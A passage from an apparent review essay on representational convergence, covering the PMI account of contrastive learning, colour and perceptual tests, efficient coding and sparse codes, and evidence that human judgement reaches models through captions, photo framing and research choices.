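SimCLR's loss trains the model to pick the real partner out of many candidates instead of judging one pair at a time, but the result is the same apart from a scale set by the temperature. This suggests why SimCLR might group cats even though its loss treats two cat photographs as a mismatch. Whiskers and tabby fur often appear in the same photograph, so a crop of one and a crop of the other have high PMI even if the two crops come from different photographs.

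The second step brings in text. Suppose that every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and that no two events share an image or a caption. Two images then co-occur exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two captions. All three have the same PMI. With $x$ for images, $y$ for captions and $z$ for events,

$$\langle f_X(x_a),f_X(x_b)\rangle-c_X=\mathrm{PMI}(z_a,z_b)=\langle f_Y(y_a),f_Y(y_b)\rangle-c_Y$$

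An image model and a text model trained separately would have the same similarity structure, up to a constant, and that structure would describe the events rather than the pixels or the words.

For example, let $a$ be a saucer, $b$ a teacup and $c$ a trophy, each with probability 0.1. Independent draws would produce any given pair with probability 0.01. Suppose saucers and teacups co-occur with probability 0.04, and saucers and trophies with probability 0.002. Using natural logarithms, the PMI is $\log 4=1.39$ for the saucer and teacup, and $\log 0.2=-1.61$ for the saucer and trophy. If half the pairs in training are real, the ideal learner gives the first pair an 80% chance of being real and the second about 17%.

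Suppose next that the captions call both the teacup and the trophy a "cup". "Cup" has probability 0.2 and co-occurs with the saucer with probability 0.042, so its PMI is $\log(0.042/0.02)=0.74$. The image model still has two values, 1.39 and −1.61, while the text model has one that matches neither. A larger text model or more captions of the same kind would not recover the distinction, because the captions no longer contain it.

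Real captions often lose information in this way, and some sentences, such as Huh and colleagues' example "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no corresponding picture. They accept that the proof fails for lossy descriptions and suggest a weaker version, in which the information shared by two kinds of data limits how well their models can agree. In a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths. The longer the description, the better its representation matched that of the image, as the weaker version predicts.

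*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) raises further objections to the PMI account. Different training sets may have different co-occurrence statistics. A representation has at most a few thousand numbers, and nobody has shown that the PMI values of billions of items can fit into so few dimensions. CLIP's learned temperature changes the optimum. It is also unclear how PMI relates to models that don't learn contrastively, which include most language models.

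Even where the idealised conditions hold, two learners may agree less than the proof suggests. Shi and colleagues analysed two contrastive objectives in a simplified setting. One recovers squared distances $D$ between items. The other recovers

$$g(D)=2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

where $t$ is the temperature. This function always increases with $D$, so both learners rank every pair of items in the same order and have exactly the same nearest neighbours. But it squeezes large distances together. At $t=0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. Shi and colleagues note that the formal version of the hypothesis requires agreement on all distances, whereas the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, which is a much weaker condition.

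### A test with colours

Colour is a good test of the PMI account because there is an established map of how people perceive it. This map, CIELAB, is a three-dimensional space designed so that distances correspond to the differences people see. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) asked whether models trained only on text arrange colour words in the same way.

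They worked from a survey in which 51 Americans named 330 colour samples, and placed each of the 18 most common names at the average CIELAB position of the samples it described. They then put the names into simple sentences about objects that come in many colours, such as skirts and fans, and extracted representations from three language models of the time. The similarities between colour names in the models matched those in CIELAB only modestly. BERT's best layer had a rank correlation of 0.24 with CIELAB, and smaller versions of BERT had lower correlations, down to 0.08 for the smallest. Simple PMI counts of which words appear near each colour name already gave 0.11 to 0.17.

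A linear map fitted from BERT's representations to CIELAB did far better, explaining about three quarters of the variation in colour beyond what a map fitted to shuffled colours could. But PMI counts did nearly as well on this test too, which suggests that much of the information is in the co-occurrence statistics themselves.

The match with human perception was closer for warm colours than for cool ones, perhaps because the objects that matter to people tend to be warm-coloured, and people talk about their colours more precisely than those of backgrounds. The match was worse for colour names that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death".

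Huh and colleagues added pixel data to the comparison. They computed how often each pair of colours occurred together in 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from small photographs. They then used the PMI values as similarities and found the three-dimensional arrangement of the colours that fitted them best. They also arranged 20 colour words in this way, once for each of two language models, using the models' distances between the words. After rotating and scaling, all three arrangements looked roughly like CIELAB, with similar colours side by side.

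The pixel calculation uses no words or labels, so language cannot be the only route to the human layout. The result is also the most direct evidence that co-occurrence statistics can lead to something like human perception, and not only to agreement between models. However, it covers only about 20 colours in three dimensions, and the likeness between the arrangements is judged by eye.

### What the networks share

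If networks converge only partly, it should be possible to separate what they share from the rest. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, did this for more than 200,000 dimensions from trained vision networks. Each dimension was a principal component, one of the independent directions along which a layer's responses vary.

They measured each dimension's universality and brain similarity. Universality is how well a linear combination of another network's responses predicts the dimension, as a median over all the other networks in the comparison. Brain similarity is how well the brain activity of people looking at the same images predicts the dimension, averaged over eight people and 872 images. They compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, networks with 19 different architectures, and networks trained on nine different tasks.

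Most dimensions had universality near zero, and these had little in common with the brain either. A small minority were highly universal, and brain activity predicted these best. The correlation between universality and similarity to the brain was between 0.61 and 0.68. Universal dimensions also tend to be the ones along which a network varies most, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to between 0.29 and 0.40, so it explains only part of the effect. Hardly any dimensions were similar to the brain but rare among networks, although one would expect to see such dimensions if a network needed a special architecture or task to be brain-like.

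When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its ten or even five most universal dimensions, RSA scores against the visual cortex rose slightly on average, and no network's score fell much. In the later layers, the universal dimensions grouped images by subject, such as people, food, animals and sports. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these mostly reflected coarse patterns of light and dark and were less similar to the brain.

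In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, the study of 162 networks, those whose dimensions recurred more widely also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. Further training on human similarity judgements made eight out of nine networks more universal. But universality had no reliable relationship with a network's size or its accuracy on ImageNet. This fits poorly with Huh and colleagues' argument that larger and more competent models should have more in common. The two studies used different models and measured different things, which may explain the disagreement.

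Bangachev and colleagues propose an account of what the shared part is. They suggest that every input has a short list of attributes, the same for all models, and that a model's representation is roughly a weighted sum of one direction per attribute:

$$f(X)=A\,(Z\odot M)+\eta$$

Here $Z$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which attributes input $X$ has. $M$ lists the weight the model gives each attribute, $A$ contains the model's direction for each attribute, and $\eta$ is noise. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A cat and a dog might share "animal", "furry" and "four-legged", whereas a candelabra has none of these. If the directions are nearly at right angles to each other, the similarity of two items depends mostly on the attributes they share. Models would then agree on close neighbours, which share many attributes, but might disagree on larger distances because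 their weights differ.

The researchers tested each part of this. They trained sparse autoencoders to recover the attributes by re-expressing each representation as a combination of a few directions out of thousands. The resulting features usually matched better across models than the original representations did, especially between image and text models. Subtracting each model's average representation, a crude way of removing its particular bias, also improved the match. Pairs of text models agreed more about common words than rare ones. Their disagreement grew roughly with one over the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error would, so it about doubled for a word that occurs a quarter as often.

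This is a more concrete proposal than "a statistical model of reality", and it can also apply to models that don't learn contrastively. But it assumes that $Z$ is the same for every learner. The experiments support this assumption for the 30 representations compared, all from models trained on human language, photographs or both.

### From agreement between models to agreement with people

Even if strong networks do converge, it doesn't follow that they converge on human perception. Chen and Bonner point out that networks trained to count the red pixels in an image would have that dimension in common, but it would have little to do with the brain. Models also converge in fields where people have no perception to match. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found similar representations of molecules, materials and proteins across 59 scientific models, according to The Decoder,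 a technology news site.

Models may agree partly for reasons other than the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights were more alike than trained ones, and attributes this to the models' shared design. The untrained models scored 0.864 and the trained ones 0.612 on centred kernel alignment, a measure that compares whole similarity tables. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure is not enough to show that models represent reality.

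The argument extends to people only if the brain is a learner under the same pressures as the models. Huh and colleagues make a reasonable case that it is. Brains and networks both have to extract structure from images and sounds, and evolution adapted human vision to tasks on which engineers also train networks, such as recognising and separating objects. But if people were close to the same optimum, networks should keep getting closer to people as they improve, and on distorted image patches the stronger classifiers match people less closely.

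The proof does not carry over to people easily either, because human senses are not one-to-one with events. Bees can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot. Two flowers that differ only in those patterns look the same to a person, just as the teacup and the trophy were both "cup" in the captions. Merging the two flowers changes the PMI values, so a bee and a person who both learned perfectly could still end up with different similarity structures. Ordinary photographs also leave out ultraviolet light, because manufacturers design cameras for human eyes. A network trained on photographs therefore loses much the same information as a person, and might match people for that reason.

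*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) builds a rival theory on this idea. An animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. Bosch and colleagues argue that two systems have similar representations to the extent that their senses, goals and surroundings overlap. Nearly all the networks in these studies learned from pictures that people took of human environments, often with categories that people named, so their agreement with people may be weak evidence about learners in general. Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be universal, since any animal that moves has to detect solid obstacles. On the Platonic view of Huh and colleagues, the remaining differences are mostly errors that should shrink as learners improve, but Bosch and colleagues argue that many are adaptations to different needs and would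 persist.

Researchers could test this by training capable networks on data from other senses or other species' surroundings and checking whether they still converge on the same structure. Existing studies have mostly sampled networks trained on data similar to what people perceive. Chen and Bonner leave open why the universal dimensions exist. Networks and brains may both recover the objects and materials that make up a scene, or both may have found an efficient way to encode natural images.

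## The view that natural images shaped human vision in the same way

Human vision developed in a world with strong visual regularities. Neighbouring points usually have similar colours, horizontal and vertical edges are more common than slanted ones, and smooth areas such as sky are more common than random speckle. If evolution and experience adapted human vision to these regularities, a network that learns them from photographs could develop similar sensitivities.

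This explanation assumes less than the Platonic representation hypothesis. It requires only that brains and networks encounter similar images and are under some pressure to handle common ones well, not that there is one best way to represent the world. If it is correct, a network trained on satellite or cell images should match human perception less well than one trained on everyday photographs.

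### Efficient coding

Fred Attneave in 1954 and Horace Barlow in 1961 proposed that sensory systems encode their usual input efficiently. A nerve cell can produce only a limited number of distinguishable responses, because its signals are noisy and use energy. An efficient system uses more of those responses for common stimuli than for rare ones.

With a single stimulus quantity, such as the brightness of a spot, the best allocation has a simple formula. Let brightness $x$ run from 0 to 1 with probability density $p(x)$, and let $S(x)$ be the response, which also runs from 0 to 1 and has $N$ distinguishable levels. Where $S$ is steep, each level covers only a narrow range of brightness:

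$$\Delta(x)=\frac{1}{N\,S'(x)}$$

Two spots within the same range give the same response, so $\Delta(x)$ is the smallest difference the system can detect. The responses carry the most information when all $N$ levels occur equally often. The probability of a level is about $p(x)\Delta(x)$. Setting this equal to $1/N$ gives

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{1}{N\,p(x)},\qquad S'(x)=p(x)$$

Sensitivity is therefore proportional to how common the stimulus is. Suppose half of all spots fall in one tenth of the brightness range and the system has 100 levels. It should use 50 levels for that tenth and the other 50 for the rest. If brightness runs from 0 to 100, each level covers 0.2 units in the common tenth and 1.8 units elsewhere, so the system discriminates common stimuli nine times more finely.

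The result depends on the system's goal. If the goal is to minimise average squared error, sensitivity should follow $p(x)^{1/3}$, according to *On the relation between statistical learning and perceptual distances* (Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues, 2021). In the example, the common tenth would get about 19 levels, and discrimination there would be only about twice as fine as elsewhere.

### Sparse codes and the visual cortex

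An image has many pixels, so an efficient code must also take account of how they are related. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described a patch of an image $I$ as a weighted sum of patterns $\phi_i$. Their algorithm looked for patterns and weights $a_i$ that minimise

$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\log\!\left(1+\frac{a_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

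The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many patterns at once, so the code is sparse, with only a few patterns active for any one image. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $\sigma$ sets the scale of the weights.

Training on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest produced 192 patterns. Most were small and striped, each with its own position, orientation and scale. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, respond to patterns of this kind. The likeness is only approximate, since the learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while those the cells respond to are about twice as long as wide.

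The stripes came from the photographs, because when Olshausen and Field trained the same algorithm on artificial images made of scattered bright pixels, it learned single pixels instead. The preference for sparseness also matters. Principal component analysis, which uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, finds patterns that extend over the whole patch, and most of them look nothing like the patterns the known cells respond to.

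Efficient coding also makes predictions about texture. Earlier work found that the local patterns that vary most across natural images are the ones people notice most. In *Rat sensitivity to multipoint statistics is predicted by efficient coding*, Caramellino, Piasini and colleagues (2021) found that the same principle predicts what rats notice.

### Networks become sensitive to what is common

People detect a small tilt more easily in a horizontal or vertical line than in a diagonal one. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found the same bias in three kinds of network trained on ImageNet. They turned a striped patch slightly and measured how much each layer's response changed. Networks with random weights did not show the bias.

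They then trained a network on photographs rotated by 45 degrees. It became more sensitive to diagonals but kept some of its sensitivity to horizontals and verticals, so part of the bias comes from the architecture, for example from pooling responses over a rectangular grid. The effect of the training images was clearer for colour. Networks were most sensitive to the hues that were most common in ImageNet, and these were roughly the hues to which people are most sensitive. Shifting every hue in the training images by 90 degrees around the colour wheel shifted the network's sensitivity to match. *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics* (Henderson and Serences, 2021) also traces orientation biases to the training images.

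It is not obvious why networks behave this way, since they lack the limitations that motivated Barlow's argument. They are noiseless once trained, and large enough to memorise millions of random images. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that gradual learning is enough to explain it. They analysed a linear network that learns to reproduce patches of photographs. The perfect solution copies its input and is equally sensitive to every principal component, but the network learns each component at a rate proportional to how much photographs vary along it. A component with a standard deviation of 10 develops ten times as fast as one with a standard deviation of 1. Whenever training stops, the network is more sensitive to the components that vary most. Brains may learn in a similar way. The linear network could detect steadily finer detail as it trained, much as children's visual acuity improves with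 age.

In people, the effects of experience are hard to separate from those of evolution. Petroff, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *The world through infant eyes*, analysed 328 hours of video from cameras worn by 75 infants in Indiana and Tamil Nadu. Horizontal and vertical edges were typically about 1.9 times as common as diagonal ones, and they were already more common in the youngest group, aged 3 to 12 weeks. Infants reliably show the orientation bias at three to four months, so experience could produce it. Petroff and colleagues also cite a study that found no significant bias in a Cree community in Quebec, whose buildings have edges at many angles. These findings don't rule out an inherited component, and efficient coding is compatible with either origin.

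### From single features to whole images

Testing the idea on whole photographs requires an estimate of how probable each photograph is, which only became practical with modern generative models. Hepburn and colleagues used one called PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. They added faint noise to each and computed

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{D_p(x,\tilde x)}{\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert}$$

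where $\tilde x$ is the noisy version and $D_p$ is a formula designed to mimic the difference people see. More probable photographs had higher sensitivity, with a rank correlation of 0.63 for one formula, MS-SSIM, and 0.51 for another, NLPD.

They also tested networks trained to compress photographs and restore them with as little pixel error as possible. Although the networks were trained without human ratings, distances between their compressed representations had a rank correlation of up to 0.77 with human ratings of 3,000 distorted images, compared with 0.63 for SSIM. This is better evidence than the first result because it involves people's judgements.

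In another experiment, Hepburn and colleagues trained compression networks on random noise instead of photographs. Networks trained to minimise pixel error reconstructed real photographs badly, while those trained to minimise NLPD or MS-SSIM did much better. The NLPD and MS-SSIM formulas evidently contain information about what photographs look like.

The follow-up, *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues, 2023), covered 48,046 CIFAR-10 photographs and five metrics, including LPIPS. The best single predictor of the metrics' sensitivity was the log-probability of the noisy image. A quadratic formula using only this value predicted sensitivity with an average correlation of 0.74. Adding the image's contrast raised the correlation to 0.77, and a flexible model that used more statistics reached 0.85.

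Most of these correlations are with metrics rather than human judgments. Some of the metrics were trained on photographs, which may be why they track image probability. In a small direct test, observers compared 30 pairs of original and noisy images and judged where the noise was less visible. One observer's scores correlated with those of the other five at about 0.92. The perceptual metrics reached 0.7 to 0.8, and the formulas based on image statistics did about as well.

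However, Hepburn and colleagues note that PixelCNN++ rates smooth images as more probable than cluttered ones, and that noise is also easier to see on a smooth background. The correlation could therefore arise because clutter hides the noise, regardless of how probable the image is. The experiment can't show whether vision evolved this masking effect because of image statistics, as a defender of efficient coding would argue. The formulas also did worse on artificial stimuli. For example, human responses to brightness level off as it increases, but the formulas' responses kept rising in a straight line.

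### A distance from probability alone

Moving from one dimension to many is also difficult because an image has a single probability, but people are more sensitive to some changes in it than to others of the same size. Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025) address this in *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* by examining how probability changes around each image. They trained a network to remove noise from ImageNet photographs. Its errors indicate which way the log-probability slopes, and their distance measure compares these slopes around two images at many noise levels.

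If images followed a Gaussian distribution, the distance along each principal component would be the change divided by the standard deviation. For example, if overall brightness had a standard deviation of 10 and a fine pattern had a standard deviation of 1, a change of 2 units would be a distance of 0.2 for brightness and 2 for the pattern. For realistic distributions, sensitivity depends on the curvature of the log-probability. This curvature can be high even where images are rare, such as between two clusters of common images, so the rule that vision is most sensitive to common stimuli does not always hold.

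On three standard collections of distorted photographs, the distance predicted human ratings about as well as the best metrics trained on such ratings, though it was learned only from unlabelled images. This is probably the strongest evidence that image statistics can explain how people judge distortion. The distance did poorly on textures, where people see two crops of the same brick wall as alike even though their pixels differ. A modified version did well on textures but poorly on the distorted photographs. Ohayon and colleagues have no general principle for choosing between the versions or for setting the lowest noise level.

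The linear network of Benjamin and colleagues became most sensitive to the directions in which photographs vary most, whereas the distance measure of Ohayon and colleagues, in the Gaussian case, is most sensitive to the directions in which photographs vary least. Saying that a visual system is fitted to natural images therefore does not yet give a single prediction about its sensitivity, because the prediction depends on what limits the system and what it is optimized to do.

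### Faces, places and words

Further along the visual pathway, the human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues developed a goal-driven approach to explaining these later stages. Researchers train a network on a task the visual system performs, usually recognising objects, and then compare the network's layers with the visual cortex. If the two are alike, the reason may be that both had to solve the same problem with similar images.

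Recognition training normally uses labels, which a developing brain mostly lacks. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, therefore trained AlexNet on ImageNet without labels. Their method, Barlow Twins, is named after Horace Barlow. Like SimCLR, it matches the representations of two altered versions of each photograph, but it also penalizes duplication among the numbers in the representation. The researchers class it as contrastive because it separates each photograph from the rest.

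They then showed the network the images that neuroscientists use to locate the brain regions. In one late layer, 35.7% of units responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or words. In an untrained network, 14.6% of units did, but their preferences did not carry over to a second set of images. Switching off the face units cut accuracy by 53 percentage points on the ten ImageNet categories that depended on them most. Dog breeds were among the worst affected. Switching off the scene units did not reduce accuracy on those categories.

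To compare the network with the brain, Prince and colleagues used scans of eight people looking at photographs. They predicted each brain region's responses using only the matching units, such as face units for face regions and scene units for scene regions, and allowed only positive weights. This is much stricter than ordinary encoding methods, which can combine all units freely. Across 515 new images, predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.58 in a main face region, 0.69 in a scene region and 0.28 in a word region. A network trained solely to recognise faces reached 0.32 in the face region. Learning to tell many kinds of image apart apparently produces a better model of that region than specialising in faces.

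### Seeing and meaning

The main objection is that this view explains what people notice in an image better than it explains which things they think belong together. A nail looks more like a pen than like a hammer, but many people would group it with the hammer. An efficient code for pixels gives no obvious reason for that grouping. Olshausen and Field left the later stages of vision unexplained. Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions VGG-16 uses to represent objects are more visual than those people use.

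The best reply is that meaning also affects image statistics, as in the PMI account. Hammers and nails appear in the same photographs, and animals share eyes, fur and outdoor settings. A learner that has to tell over a million photographs apart can use such regularities, and the category-selective units show that some do. This reply works well for broad categories but is less convincing for finer judgements, because a unit that separates faces from scenes need not arrange tools or animals as people would. Prince and colleagues accept that their 515 images do not closely test how the network represents differences between individual faces.

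Some fairly basic perceptual abilities don't emerge from training on natural images either, at least in older networks. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, tested AlexNet on displays of 256 small striped patches. In half of the displays, 12 of the patches lined up to form a curve. Linear probes on an ImageNet-trained network detected the curve with at most 68% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Further training on the task raised this to 94.3%, so the architecture could support the ability even though training on ImageNet had not produced it.

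ImageNet's photographs are also only loosely "natural images", because people chose them to illustrate 1,000 named categories. Some of the structure that Prince and colleagues found without using labels may therefore reflect those choices.

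## The view that the training data already contain human judgement

People wrote the text and took nearly all the photographs in these training sets. A network might therefore match human judgement simply because its training data contain it.

Human judgement could reach a model by three routes. People record which things belong together in captions and other text. Photographers choose what to photograph, and they centre and frame what matters to them. Researchers keep the training methods and models that behave as they expect. Self-supervised models such as SimCLR and DINOv3 train without text, so the first route does not apply to them, but the other two still can. Showing that a network never saw a caption is therefore not enough to refute this view.

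### How captions group images

CLIP's loss contains no term that compares two images, but Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, prove that training of this kind compares them indirectly. They analyse a simpler loss that treats real pairs as CLIP's does and penalises the squared similarity of mismatched ones. The best image representations under this loss are the same, up to scaling and rotation, as those from contrastive training on images alone, if the matching images come from a particular lottery. The lottery draws a caption $t$ at random, then draws two images independently from those that have this caption. The probability of drawing images $x$ and $x'$ is

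$$P_T(x,x')=\sum_t P(t)\,P(x\mid t)\,P(x'\mid t)$$

Captions link pictures as cropping and recolouring do in SimCLR, but they can also link pictures that cropping cannot, such as photographs of funny dogs in different poses and styles.

*Learning Visual Representations via Language-Guided Sampling* (El Banani, Desai and Johnson, 2023) uses pairs of owl photographs to contrast how similar images look with how similarly people describe them. Two photographs of snowy owls may differ in pose and background, but people describe both as snowy owls. Two owls of different species in the same pose look alike, and a self-supervised image model places them close together, but people describe them differently.

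Suppose a training set has four equally common photographs: a snowy owl flying, a snowy owl perched, a great horned owl flying and a great horned owl perched. The captions name only the species. The lottery picks the caption "snowy owl" half the time, and each of its two draws is then equally likely to give either snowy owl photograph. It therefore draws the flying snowy owl and then the perched one with probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac18$. Two independent draws from all four photographs would give the same result with probability $\tfrac1{16}$. Under the simpler loss, the ideal inner product of two images' representations is the ratio of these probabilities (its logarithm is the PMI). The ratio is 2 for the two snowy owls, so their representations end up at the same point. It is 0 for the two perched owls, which never share a caption, so their representations end up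 at right angles.

Now suppose the captions say "bird in flight" and "perched bird" instead. The representations of the two perched owls end up at the same point, and those of the two snowy owls end up at right angles to each other. The photographs are the same, so the change comes only from what people chose to mention.

Both groups checked that captions group images in useful ways. Zhang, Wang and Wang gave SimCLR extra matching pairs, each an image and its nearest neighbour according to CLIP, and the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet rose from 61.2% to 67.4%. El Banani and colleagues used a language model to find images with similar captions in a collection of 12 million, and trained SimCLR to match those images instead of altered copies of one photograph. This network recognised objects better across 15 test collections, with the largest gains on car models, bird species and kinds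 of food, which look alike but have different names. These experiments test recognition of named categories, so they confirm that the mechanism works but don't show how much of the agreement with human similarity judgements it explains.

### What photographers choose

People tend to centre photographs on whatever interests them, and *Corner Cases* (2025) describes the resulting bias in image collections. It cites an experiment in which classifiers were tested on zoomed-in crops from different parts of images and did best on the central crop.

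This habit helps self-supervised training. If a dog fills the middle of a picture, both of the crops that SimCLR matches probably show part of the dog, and the network learns that a muzzle goes with a tail. In a street scene, one crop might show a cyclist and the other a shop window. According to *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020), networks trained on pictures of single objects distinguish objects better than those trained on whole scenes. Training on individual objects cut out of the scenes recovered much of the benefit. *Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) found that random cropping works poorly when objects are small and off-centre. In one comparison, a self-supervised network trained with random cropping scored 16.5 percentage points lower than one trained with labels.

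ImageNet is selective in other ways too. *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) points out that the dataset's categories are about equally common, unlike things in the world, and that many differ in a few clear features, as bird species do. Larger collections, such as DINOv3's Instagram pictures and CLIP's search results, also reflect human choices.

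Framing explains why a network learns about objects without labels, but it explains less well which objects the network represents as similar. Centring cats and dogs in photographs would not by itself lead the network to represent them as similar. The rest of the picture might, because people photograph both animals on sofas and in gardens. But then the similarity comes from co-occurrence, as in the account of Huh and colleagues, except that people chose what appeared together in the picture.

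### What researchers keep

Huh and colleagues, the main proponents of the view that models converge on the structure of the world, acknowledge a "sociological bias" in their evidence. Researchers often want systems that reason and perform like people. If they develop only the designs that come closest, the resulting models will resemble people even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible. Models may also resemble one another because successful designs have to suit the available computer chips.

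Human judgement can influence a model even when its training loss uses no labels, as with SimCLR. Its designers compared ways of altering photographs by testing how well a linear probe could recover ImageNet's categories from the learned representations. They kept the combination that worked best, so human categories influenced the method.

This kind of selection is hard to measure, because researchers rarely publish the designs they abandon. The available evidence suggests that it has only a modest effect on how well networks match human similarity judgements. Researchers have selected vision networks for ImageNet accuracy for over a decade, yet among strong classifiers, the more accurate ones agree slightly less with people about distorted image patches. For whole objects, *Words Are All You Need?* (Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation of only 0.26 between a network's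 ImageNet accuracy and its match with human similarity ratings. Some networks, such as BEiT, were very accurate but matched people poorly.

### Predicting similarity from descriptions

If text transmits human similarity judgements, we should be able to predict them from text alone. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (2022), reasoning that people tend to describe similar things in similar ways. They used six sets of 120 photographs that already had similarity ratings.

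They represented each photograph in two ways without using its pixels. The first applied ConceptNet Numberbatch, a word model that draws on a database of common-sense relations between concepts, to the photograph's short label, such as "red onion". The second applied the language model BERT to about 15 free descriptions per photograph, written by 328 people in the United States. They fitted a linear reweighting to the human ratings and tested it on photographs left out of the fitting. The table gives the share of the variation in human ratings that each representation explained, with an image network from earlier work for comparison.

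| Photographs | Labels | Descriptions | Both | Image network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Automobiles | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Fruits | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Vegetables | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Furniture | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Various objects | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

A few words about each picture did better than this network's representation of the picture. For automobiles, whether two photographs had the same label was enough to explain 69% of the variation. But the advantage of text depends on the fitting, since without it the image network explained 37% on average, the labels 35% and the descriptions 23%.

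*Words Are All You Need?* extended the comparison to 611 pretrained networks, most for images and the rest for audio and video. The human data covered photographs of animals, furniture and vegetables, recordings of actors speaking with various emotions, and clips of people doing things like picking apples. For the new text data, participants either wrote captions or played a game in which they added short tags and rated the tags of earlier players.

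In all three media, the text-based methods generally matched human similarity ratings better than the networks did. Combining text with a network's representation did better still, so the two must contain partly different information. No method agreed with people as well as people agree with one another. The quality of the text mattered a good deal. For the video clips, tags from the end of the game correlated with human ratings at 0.74, tags from its first round at 0.44, and the dataset's own category labels at 0.64. Captions written by software gave poor results.

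*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2026) used human readers in place of the language model. Sixty-three people arranged 100 photographs of scenes by similarity and, in a separate session, arranged one-sentence captions of the same scenes. The two average arrangements had a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation between individuals was only 0.16, so the agreement is mostly in the averages. Caption arrangements by people who had not yet seen the photographs still predicted activity in the visual cortex of other people looking at the photographs.

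Simkova and colleagues also compared two versions of one vision network, with the same design, training images and random starting points. One learned to name the categories in a picture, and the other learned to reproduce a language model's representation of the picture's caption. The caption-trained version matched the human arrangements better, and it also did better than DINOv2, a larger self-supervised network. Learning from descriptions can evidently make a vision network more human-like. Testing whether human choices explain the agreement in networks trained without captions requires separate experiments that remove the language or the chosen photographs.

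### Colours, tones and tastes in text

A bare sensation, such as a musical tone or a shade of blue, is harder to put into words than a photograph. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much of people's perception of such sensations a model can recover from text. They had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli. The models received each stimulus only as a written specification, such as a tone's frequency or the six-character code that web pages use for a colour. Each prompt included three example ratings from people. The table gives the highest correlation with human data among the three models.

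| Sense | What people compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.84 |
| Consonants | 16 recorded speech sounds | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 |

The consonant result is better than it looks, because agreement between two halves of the human participants was only 0.63 for consonants, compared with 0.95 for pitch.

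The ratings were also structured like human judgements. A map of GPT-4's colour ratings formed the colour wheel, in which violet lies next to red although their wavelengths are far apart. For pitch, rated similarity fell as tones moved further apart but rose sharply at exactly one octave, as it does for Western listeners. A map of GPT-3's pitch ratings formed a spiral with one turn per octave.

The models could have memorised published ratings for four of the senses, but the pitch and consonant data were new. GPT-4 didn't depend on tables of standard musical notes either, since shifting every tone slightly off pitch left its correlation at 0.95. It more likely drew on the large amount people have written about octaves, which it often mentioned when explaining its ratings. If so, the training data still contained human judgement about pitch, but as theory rather than examples.

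GPT-4 was also trained on images, but this doesn't seem to explain the colour result, because it improved on the older models by about as much for pitch, taste and consonants as for colour. Showing it the actual colours gave a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.79 for colour names such as "azure" and 0.53 for lists of words that people associated with each colour.

### Where the two views predict different things

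If models learn similarity from what people write, they should pick up differences between cultures, repeat human mistakes, and match people less well on subjects that people rarely write about. None of this follows from the view that good learners converge on the structure of the world, which is the same whatever language people speak.

Colour names can test the cultural prediction because Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*sinij*) and light blue (*goluboj*). Marjieh and colleagues asked 103 English speakers, 51 Russian speakers and the GPT models to name 330 colours, choosing from 15 names in the relevant language. The most common answer from Russian speakers was *sinij* for 29 colours and *goluboj* for 26, while GPT-4's was *sinij* for 18 and *goluboj* for 33. The colour codes were the same in both languages, so only the language can account for the extra division of blue.

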